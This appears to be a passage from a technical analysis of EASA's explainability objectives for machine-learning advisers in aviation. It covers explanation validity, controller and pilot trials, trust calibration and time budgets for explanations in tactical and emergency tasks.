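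Each approach can go wrong. A default suits some people badly. A controller who takes over a workstation may not notice that the previous one had switched off the medium explanations, and could assume there was no objection about C because none is shown. An adaptive display might remove a line just as the controller looks for it. An applicant should therefore fix a minimum that no setting can remove, and the predicted separation is an obvious candidate.

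### True of the traffic or true of the model

An explanation at any of the three levels could be clear, relevant and brief enough, and still be wrong. EXP-17 addresses this by having the applicant ensure that the specified explanation is valid for every output relevant to the user's tasks. EASA doesn't define validity in the objective and gives no MOC for it. The word could reasonably mean at least three things: that the explanation describes the traffic accurately, that it describes the model accurately, or that the applicant has specified the right explanation for the job.

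The difference matters when the adviser is a neural network. "Turning B would bring it within 4 NM of C" describes the traffic, so ordinary software can work it out from positions and speeds with the formula above, without access to the network. Software can't use that formula to confirm "Chosen for the smallest extra distance", because that is a claim about the model.

Suppose the network learned from controllers who nearly always turned northbound aircraft, because the westbound route was busier. It now turns aircraft A because A is flying north. The explanation "A, because turning B would conflict with C" is clear and correct about the traffic, but it gives the wrong reason for the network's choice.

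A controller might not care on this occasion, since turning A is a good idea anyway. The explanation does harm later, when C is close to A and the network turns A again, towards C. The controller has learned from the explanation that the adviser takes third aircraft into account, so they expect it to turn B and have less reason to check than before reading the explanation.

An applicant can test for this by removing C from the input and running the network again. The result is still an ordinary traffic situation, unlike a runway image with a grey rectangle on it, so the network is less likely to react to the alteration itself. If it still proposes turning A, C was not necessary for the proposal. Suppose the applicant tests 200 proposals attributed to a third aircraft, and only 30 change when that aircraft is removed. The explanations are then a poor guide to what the network's proposals depend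 on, although some of the other 170 explanations may be partly right, because two factors can each be enough to produce the same proposal.

Even a rule-based system can give people a false idea of how it works. One example is Hawk, an agent from Project Bluebird. According to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers can infer from Hawk's past instructions whether its behaviour is consistent with having a plan. But Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction, so a controller who relies on it to follow a longer plan would be mistaken.

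An explanation can be faithful to the model but still be one that a controller can't use. If a simple sum replaced the network, with a positive total meaning "turn A" and a negative one "turn B", the display might read: A's speed +0.31, B's heading +0.22, time of day −0.08, total +0.45. This is exactly what the model computed, so the explanation is faithful. But it gives no information about distance, a third aircraft or alternatives, so the controller can't tell whether the turn is safe.

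EASA's note that applicants may reuse methods from EXP-03 for some of the operational objectives carries this risk. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* presents gradient scores for six inputs as bar charts and suggests that they can build operators' trust, but it reports no trial with controllers. Its scores were misleading about a no-fly zone that never moved. A developer may learn something from such a chart, but it does not meet EXP-12 even if every bar is correct.

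The Alicante assistant avoids much of the problem by explaining very little. Its main explanation for an aircraft's place in the sequence is "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. This time comes directly from the optimisation algorithm, so the explanation accurately describes the system. The time can still be wrong, because the algorithm relies on a learned model's estimate of when each aircraft will land. The explanation is still useful, because a controller can spot a landing time that looks too early.

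Venditti and colleagues treat operational explainability as starting once the system has produced its explanations, so the only remaining question is how to present them. This is a sensible division of labour, but someone else must then ensure that the explanations are valid, and under EXP-17 the applicant has to make sure that this happens.

The most practical approach for the conflict adviser is to build explanations mainly from consequences that conventional software can check, and to use the word "because" only where tests on the network support it. The applicant can then compare predicted separations with those in recorded flights. Such explanations justify a proposal without showing how the network produced it, so a strict reader could fairly object that they leave out what EASA's definition covers. They still serve EXP-12 better than reasons that haven't been checked.

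### What controllers made of the explanations

The best-documented experiment had a surprising baseline. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, report the ARTIMATION trial, in which 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students at the end of their training worked on conflicts in a simulator. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the better ones, supplied the resolutions. Participants saw them in one of three displays:

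- The "black box" showed the proposed tracks, the instructions in order and the minimum distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where tracks were safe and red areas where they led to conflicts, based on the solutions the algorithm had explored.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for up to a minute, drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. Each display came with three conflicts, the first a warm-up, and the researchers varied the order. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

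| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
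| I would like to use this tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| It would increase my accuracy | 3.44 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

The extra explanations did not improve people's sense of why the algorithm had chosen a solution, and they made the solution itself harder to understand. One likely reason is that the "black box" already showed what to do and how far apart the aircraft would pass, which is close to the brief version above. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with longer ones and provides little evidence about the effect of giving none.

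Confidence was slightly higher with the two richer displays, but the ratings probably come from only nine respondents, not all 21, because nearly all the averages are whole numbers divided by nine (4.56 is 41 divided by 9). If so, the largest difference in confidence is a total of three scale points across nine people. The accuracy ratings are opinions about the tool and don't measure how well anyone resolved a conflict. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations aren't always necessary and see promise in using them for training.

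MAHALO, a larger study, instead examined whether an adviser should copy the controller's own style or explain its proposals. Thirty-six controllers in two countries first resolved conflicts on their own, and the team used the recordings to train models of their preferences. In the main trials, the proposals followed the individual controller's style, the group's average style or an optimised solution. The display showed a basic line, a diagram, or a diagram with text.

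Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers responded more positively to proposals that matched the separation distance they preferred. The display had no main effect, meaning that its effect averaged over all the proposals was not detectable, but it did interact with style. Such an average can hide a lot. If the diagram made people 10 points more likely to accept unfamiliar proposals and 10 points less likely to accept familiar ones, the average effect would be zero. (That is an illustration. Their summary doesn't give the direction or size of the interaction.)

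They also conclude that the benefits were greatest when proposals matched the controller's style and transparency was low, and that an effective system doesn't necessarily need transparency. The second conclusion is too strong as a guide to safety. A controller who sees the expected proposal needs little explanation, but the controller and a model trained to imitate that controller may both be making the same mistake.

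A two-by-two scheme from the project has the same limitation. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* labels an adviser "confusing" if "It's doing the right thing, but I don't understand why", and "peculiar" if it does a strange thing for reasons the controller understands. "Right" and "strange" here describe how closely the advice matches the controller's way of working, so a peculiar proposal can be the better one. An explanation has most to contribute in that case.

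Controllers have sometimes rejected even their own earlier solutions when they believed that automation had produced them. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) ran simulations with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. A difference in strategy alone can't explain such rejections. The solution was presumably as good as when the controller first chose it, so acceptance is a poor measure of whether a proposal is correct.

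In the newest study, Procter and colleagues looked more closely at what controllers do with an explanation by asking them to think aloud while they watched two agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules, while the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of many aircraft together. Both displays listed recent instructions and highlighted the "relevant aircraft", those that constrain what the agent can do with the selected aircraft. Falcon's display also showed its complete plans.

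The highlighting helped controllers find faults. Hawk once treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, and a controller objected that the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, closing a 5 NM gap takes 25 minutes. The controllers had identified a rule that was too cautious, which is close to what EXP-12 is for. In another case, they could see what Hawk was doing but not why it kept steering an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation.

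One controller described the plans in Falcon's fuller display as "a lot to interpret" and saw advantages in both agents. Trust depended mostly on performance. Controllers grew more negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to act early, and they could distrust transparent and safe behaviour if it fell short of their professional standards.

The findings are preliminary, and the study had no group without the displays, so it can't show how much the highlighting improved decisions. Neither agent is a neural network. Hawk's own rules pick out the aircraft it treats as relevant, so the display is almost guaranteed to be valid. A designer who used the same highlighting for an adviser based on a neural network would first have to show that the network responds to those aircraft.

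Across the three projects, controllers understood more when the explanation used their own concepts and less when it added much to read. Effects on trust were small or varied with how well the system behaved. Acceptance depended more on similarity to the controller's own habits than on explanation. There is much less evidence on performance, which matters most for safety. In the icing experiments, which did measure performance, pilots handled the aircraft worse with wrong information than with no aid.

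### Whether explanations should aim at trust

EASA treats explanation as only one of several influences on trust, which also include the system's maturity and the assurance process behind it. It warns that poor interaction and reliability can damage trust so badly that users turn the system off.

Research on controllers supports this wider view. An on-screen explanation is only a small part of what leads them to accept and trust a tool. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) concludes that information alone doesn't secure acceptance, because the system must also be useful and easy to work with. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed and interviewed British controllers and trainees, and describe their tools as part of a "trust architecture" that keeps the whole service dependable. *Interpersonal trust,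 institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) adds that controllers continuously reassess colleagues and institutions as well as tools, and recommends training them on an agent's strengths and limitations.

A more serious objection is that explanations should not aim to raise trust. If the adviser is sometimes wrong, an explanation that raises trust in all its proposals will also raise trust in the wrong ones. Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are suitable and 50 are not. The acceptance figures below are invented to show the effect.

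| Explanation | Suitable proposals accepted | Unsuitable proposals accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 78% |
| Persuasive | 912 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 95% |
| Informative | 855 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 86% |

The persuasive explanation leads to more acceptance than the informative one, and would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire, but it doubles the number of bad turns that reach a pilot. The informative explanation leads to less acceptance but cuts the bad turns from 20 to 5.

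EASA acknowledges in its 2026 conference paper that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system. The criterion in EXP-12 fits the informative explanation well. But in the MOC for EXP-13, EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more to build trust and accept the decision. An applicant that followed this reasoning would give the least material for checking to the users least inclined to check. Expertise and available time are much better reasons to shorten an explanation.

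Trust still matters, because an advisory system can't prevent conflicts if controllers ignore it. The 190 good proposals rejected without an explanation were a loss. Procter and colleagues rightly argue that transparency lets controllers decide whether an agent's behaviour deserves trust, though it doesn't guarantee that they will trust it.

To find out whether an explanation helps with that decision, an applicant has to include bad proposals in its trials. ARTIMATION showed participants the best solution its algorithm had found, so their agreement didn't show whether they would have caught a poor one. If the true acceptance rates for bad proposals were 40% without an explanation and 10% with one, a trial would usually detect the difference with about 40 bad proposals in each condition, provided the answers were independent. Several answers from the same controller aren't independent, so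 a trial that collects them would need more. The bad proposals should also be rare among the good ones, since controllers who meet one every few minutes will check far more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift.

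## When the explanation is given

Timeliness is the remaining attribute on EASA's list, and two objectives cover it. Even a correct and relevant explanation does not help a controller who reads it after giving the instruction. Under EXP-15, the applicant defines when explanations will be available, considering how time-critical the situation is, the user's needs and the operational impact. Under EXP-16, the user can request an explanation, or more detail on one, "when needed". Neither objective sets a limit in seconds, so the applicant must work out the timing for each task.

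### Before, during and after

The anticipated MOC covers both objectives and starts before the flight. Users learn in training how a system works, and later use that knowledge to interpret what it does. EASA calls this latent explainability, because users work out the explanation themselves. A controller who knows that the conflict adviser favours the turn that adds the least distance doesn't need to read that beside every proposal. Users can also learn at this stage how an airline has customised a system.

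Latent explainability requires no reading during the task, but it depends on the user's memory and on the system still behaving as the instructor described. If the developer retrains the network and the adviser starts to favour turning the slower aircraft, controllers will keep explaining its proposals by the old reason, and the display may not show that the reason is out of date. Each time the applicant replaces a network, it can check whether trained users still predict the proposals correctly.

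During operation, EASA times the explanation relative to the system's decision or action. Information should come beforehand if the outcome affects how the operation is conducted. EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear. Lowering the gear changes the aircraft's performance, so the crew should know before it moves and have a chance to acknowledge the information. Advance notice also avoids startling them. Strategic information with a long-term effect, which could include a new route around distant storms, should come during the decision or action.

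EASA gives four cases for explaining afterwards:

- The situation is time-critical, so the user has no need for an explanation in real time and would not benefit from one.
- The applicant has programmed the explanation to come later "for any justified reason".
- The user asks for it, either to understand more or after putting the system on hold before it acted.
- The system provides it by design, to reinforce trust and update the user's awareness of the situation.

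The second case is broad enough to cover almost any delay. The third is partly misplaced, because a user who has put the system on hold gets the explanation before the action.

A bigger difficulty is that the sequence depends on when the system decides. That works for landing gear, but the conflict adviser chooses in a fraction of a second, and the controller then has about a minute to accept or reject its choice. An explanation given after the adviser's decision can still reach the controller before they decide, and the controller's decision is the one that changes the traffic. For a Level 1B system, an applicant should therefore define the timing relative to the user's decision.

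### Actions that are both tactical and urgent

EASA adds in a note that the more the information concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action. But many short-term tactical actions are urgent, and EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation in urgent situations.

Two other passages in Issue 02 make it harder to conclude that a system should give no explanation. Under the MOC on the level of detail, explanations should be shorter when time is short, but still given. Under HF-07, one of the objectives on teamwork, a system should detect poor decisions by the user in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist them. A pilot is unlikely to reverse a decision because of an alert that gives no reason, whereas an alert such as "Terrain ahead" includes one and takes half a second to read.

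The examples below are illustrative, apart from the landing gear. The two statements conflict only for the middle three.

| Action | Time before it must start | Before or at the start | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the landing gear on a normal approach | A minute or more | Intent and reason, with a chance to refuse | More detail on request |
| Brake for a vehicle on the taxiway | A second or two | "Braking, vehicle" | What the sensors detected |
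| Break off an automatic landing | A few seconds | "Going around, runway blocked" | Why the system judged it blocked |
| Climb to avoid another aircraft | A few seconds | "Climb" | Where the other aircraft was |
| Reroute around storms an hour ahead | Many minutes | Proposed route and main reason | Full comparison of routes |

The best way to reconcile the statements is to separate intent from explanation. A pilot knows what to expect from "Climb", but like a monitor's flag, it isn't an explanation under EASA's definition. EASA's wording partly supports this reading, since "information" comes before an action while "explanation" can wait until after an urgent one. But EASA uses the two words loosely in the same passage and never draws the distinction, so an applicant that relies on the distinction should agree on it with the certifiers early.

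The experimental auto-taxi system that Boeing is studying with EASA divides information in a similar way. The system receives a taxi clearance by radio, plans a route and asks the pilots to approve it before the aircraft moves. While taxiing, it provides its intent, goals and constraints in real time, and it keeps a more detailed log for maintenance staff. The pilots can also request explanations.

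Waiting for the pilot's approval works for the route but not for emergency braking. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 15 metres a second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres to stop, and waiting three seconds for approval would add another 46 metres. The system therefore has to brake immediately and announce that it is doing so.

If a system can break off a landing, its designer can spread the explanation over three stages. In training, pilots learn which conditions cause the system to go around. On the approach, the system briefly announces the manoeuvre and, if possible, the condition that caused it. The rest comes only after the pilots have the aircraft climbing safely and have dealt with the flaps, landing gear and radio.

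A delayed explanation can't wait indefinitely, because the pilots will soon decide whether to use the system for another landing attempt. If low sun caused a false detection of an obstacle, they need to know before they turn back towards the same runway. The deadline for the explanation is therefore the next decision that depends on it. A fixed delay of five minutes might miss that deadline, even if it is convenient for the designer.

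### A time budget for three tasks

To find out how much explanation fits, start from the time $T$ in which the action must begin to take effect and subtract everything else the user has to do:

$$t_{\text{explain}} = T-(t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}})$$

Avoiding a collision is the shortest of the three tasks. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry, instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Its design assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds of the first instruction and within 2.5 seconds if the instruction changes. TCAS II doesn't use machine learning, but a replacement that did would have to work within the same few seconds. If the pilot takes 4 seconds to hear the first instruction, disconnect the autopilot and move the controls, only 1 second is left for an explanation.

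TCAS II already relies on preparation. It usually announces nearby traffic 10 to 15 seconds before it gives an instruction, and pilots train to follow the instruction without waiting for a reason. The 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany shows why the training matters. A Russian airliner's crew got a TCAS instruction to climb and a controller's instruction to descend. They descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was following its own TCAS instruction to descend, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. A longer cockpit message could hardly have resolved the conflicting instructions in 5 seconds. International procedures now direct pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

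The conflict between aircraft A and B leaves more time. In the earlier example, A had to turn within about 70 seconds. Suppose the controller spends 15 seconds finishing an exchange with another aircraft, 10 deciding, and 10 giving the instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it. The pilot then needs another 15 seconds to start the turn. That leaves about 20 seconds for the explanation.

Deciding whether to divert to an airport other than the planned one can take much longer. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) interviewed professional pilots about such decisions in *Beyond Recommendations*. One pilot said that a crew could spend hours on the analysis but might have fuel for only half an hour. A sick passenger shortens the time further. If the crew has five minutes to choose an airport and spends three of them talking to the cabin, the airline and air traffic control, it has two minutes left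 for everything else.

| Task | Time available | Everything else | Left for an explanation | Words at four a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance manoeuvre | 5 s | 4 s | 1 s | 4 |
| Controller's conflict | 70 s | 50 s | 20 s | 80 |
| Urgent diversion | 300 s | 180 s | 120 s | 480 |

The 5 seconds are a design assumption of TCAS II, and the 70 seconds come from the geometry of the conflict. The diversion time and the "everything else" column are assumptions that an applicant would have to replace with measurements from its own simulator.

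The adviser's brief explanation in the earlier example has 17 words, the medium one 48 and the full one 95. At four words a second, they take about 4, 12 and 24 seconds to read, so the controller can finish the medium version in the 20 seconds available, but not the full one. If the controller notices the proposal 15 seconds late, there is only time for the brief version. The line most likely to change the decision should therefore come first, because the controller may not have time to read the rest.

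The system also needs time to compute the explanation. Suppose one run of the runway network takes 20 milliseconds and one run of the much smaller adviser takes 0.1 milliseconds. LIME with 1,000 altered copies would then take 20 seconds for the runway image but 0.1 seconds for the adviser. Exact Shapley values for an adviser with 30 inputs need $2^{30}$ runs, or about 30 hours. VeriX takes 175 seconds on average for a handwritten digit, which is longer than even the diversion allows. Running copies in parallel helps, but an aircraft's computers may have little spare capacity.

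For the adviser, reading an explanation usually takes longer than computing it. Ordinary software can check almost instantly whether turning B would create a conflict with C, and running the network again without C also takes almost no time. For a network that processes camera images, computing an explanation can take longer than the whole manoeuvre, so any reason shown at the time has to come from something simpler, such as a range check that has already failed.

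A slow explanation can also be out of date when it appears. An airliner at 480 knots flies 2.7 nautical miles in 20 seconds, and the adviser may have changed its proposal in that time. The system should store the inputs with each proposal, so that an explanation requested later gives the reason for the proposal the controller saw.

The runway sequence assistant at Alicante receives aircraft positions every second, so it has to deal with frequent changes. Venditti and colleagues have it give a short reason when the sequence changes although no aircraft has finished its take-off or landing and the controller has done nothing to cause the change. For instance, an arriving aircraft may have slowed down, or a departing one may have started its engines. This is a sensible trigger, since controllers are likely to wonder about a change they didn't cause.

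### Support that begins before the emergency

A system can do much of the computing for a diversion before anything goes wrong, and the pilots can do much of their reading then too. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, including the weather and runways at each, the flying time to it and the fuel left on arrival.

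Eight pilots used each of four versions. One had only the map and table. Another ranked the airports after an emergency and recommended up to three, with yellow highlights where an airport barely met a criterion and red where it failed one. A third made no recommendations, but showed highlights throughout normal flight and adapted them to the emergency. The last showed highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, so the experiment tested the timing and form of support, not machine learning.

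All pilots faced the same three events in the same order: an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before they were due to land there. In the last event, the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not factor in all the other aircraft diverting there. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

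| Version | Over-reliant pilots, Hamburg closure | Average time saved compared with the plain table, engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Map and table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

Recommendations alone made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic than the plain table did. Chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 2% of the time (one-sided p = 0.02). This is moderate evidence, as it would narrowly miss the usual stricter threshold for three comparisons. The evidence that continuous support prevents the problem is much weaker, because on the same kind of test, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 6 against 3 about 16% of the time.

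Highlights could also mislead. Berlin was a good choice, but its runway was slightly wet and the system marked this in red. Several pilots considered the wetness harmless but still found the colour hard to ignore. So replacing a recommendation with hints isn't enough to remove bias.

All three forms of support saved time after the engine failure, though the result for recommendations alone was less certain (p = 0.066). During the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone. The 95% interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster, so this is only suggestive. But 82 seconds would be a large part of the two minutes in the diversion budget. After the airport closure, when nobody was in a hurry, the versions didn't differ significantly.

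Zhang and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the medical case. Many pilots with continuous support had already chosen Casablanca in case they needed to land quickly. When the system recommended it, they could treat this as confirmation of their own plan, whereas pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it from the beginning. The measured time starts when pilots call up the system or switch it to emergency mode, so it excludes this preparation. Continuous support moved some of the work into cruise, when time is less pressing, and may not have reduced the total amount of work.

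Preparation also lost much of its value when events interrupted it. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, and then had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, which was the wrong plan because the airport would stay closed for hours.

The Hanover result is also relevant to latent explainability. Before the flights, Zhang and colleagues told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table, which didn't include traffic, and encouraged them to think beyond the display. Yet six of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations missed the traffic, even though the briefing was in the same 90-minute session. Knowing about the limitation in general evidently didn't make them check for traffic at the right moment. A note beside Hanover saying "Diverting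 traffic not considered" would have taken a second to read.

Some pilots suggested showing a recommendation only after they had made their own choice. One compared this with a captain who keeps quiet about a favourite airport so that the first officer will speak freely. In the earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review, asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance but made systems less pleasant to use. Most studies of recommendations used simple tasks and people without specialist training. Most diversions allow time for the delay, but it would use up perhaps half of the controller's 20 seconds, and there is no time for it in collision avoidance.

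The pilots flew alone, whereas airliners have two pilots, and a second pilot might have raised the question of traffic. The experiment also varied when support began, not when a particular explanation appeared. Neither this experiment nor the earlier trials with controllers compared the same explanation before, during and after an action, so they don't directly test EASA's sequence.

Starting early helps only if the system detects the problem before the user does. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a learned model that warns pilots when an approach is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. The model uses data from 10 to 4 miles before the runway. Many airlines require a stable approach by 1,000 feet, which on a normal glide path is about 3 nautical miles out. At 140 knots, a warning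 at 4 miles would come only about 25 seconds before that point. Pilots in focus groups said that they usually recognise an unstable approach themselves and know how to respond. The project still had to define how much notice would make the warning useful. A sensible measure would be how many seconds the warning comes before pilots recognise the problem themselves.

### Whether users ask for more

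EXP-16 assumes that users will request detail when they need it. But controllers at Alicante told Venditti and colleagues that at peak times they might want only the sequence and a brief reason, and that they would look at the detailed steps in calmer moments. These were preferences stated in early consultations, not counts of what controllers opened while working.

The pilots in the diversion experiment behaved similarly. In the medical emergency, most looked only at the first airport in the table. After the engine failure, they tended to compare the first few. After the airport closure, when they had plenty of time, they mostly came up with their own options. People who stop comparing airports under pressure are unlikely to open a second page about one of them, although Zhang and colleagues didn't measure requests for detail at different workloads.

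Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the system's figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach or whether the fuel figure allowed for the final reserve. Four asked how it weighted the criteria, and only three asked why it had given a particular recommendation. Training or a better column heading could answer most of the common questions before the flight, leaving fewer to answer when pilots are busy.

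A more serious limitation of requests is that users may not know what to ask about. A pilot who hasn't thought about traffic at Hanover has no reason to ask whether the system considered it. The same applies to a controller who doesn't know that the adviser's forecast is six hours old. An applicant therefore shouldn't rely on EXP-16 to reveal an omission that could overturn a proposal. If the system can detect that an omission matters, it should show the omission without being asked, as it should with a doubtful assumption. Otherwise, the procedure should include a specific check.

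If users rarely request the detailed explanation in a trial, they may have understood the short one, had no time for a longer one or seen nothing to question. To tell these apart, an applicant should give some of the bad proposals in its trials a fault that only the detailed explanation reveals, and present them in both light and heavy traffic. If controllers open the detailed explanation for 30 of 40 such proposals in light traffic but only 5 of 40 in heavy traffic, it is useful for learning about the system but can't serve as a safeguard when the sector is busy.
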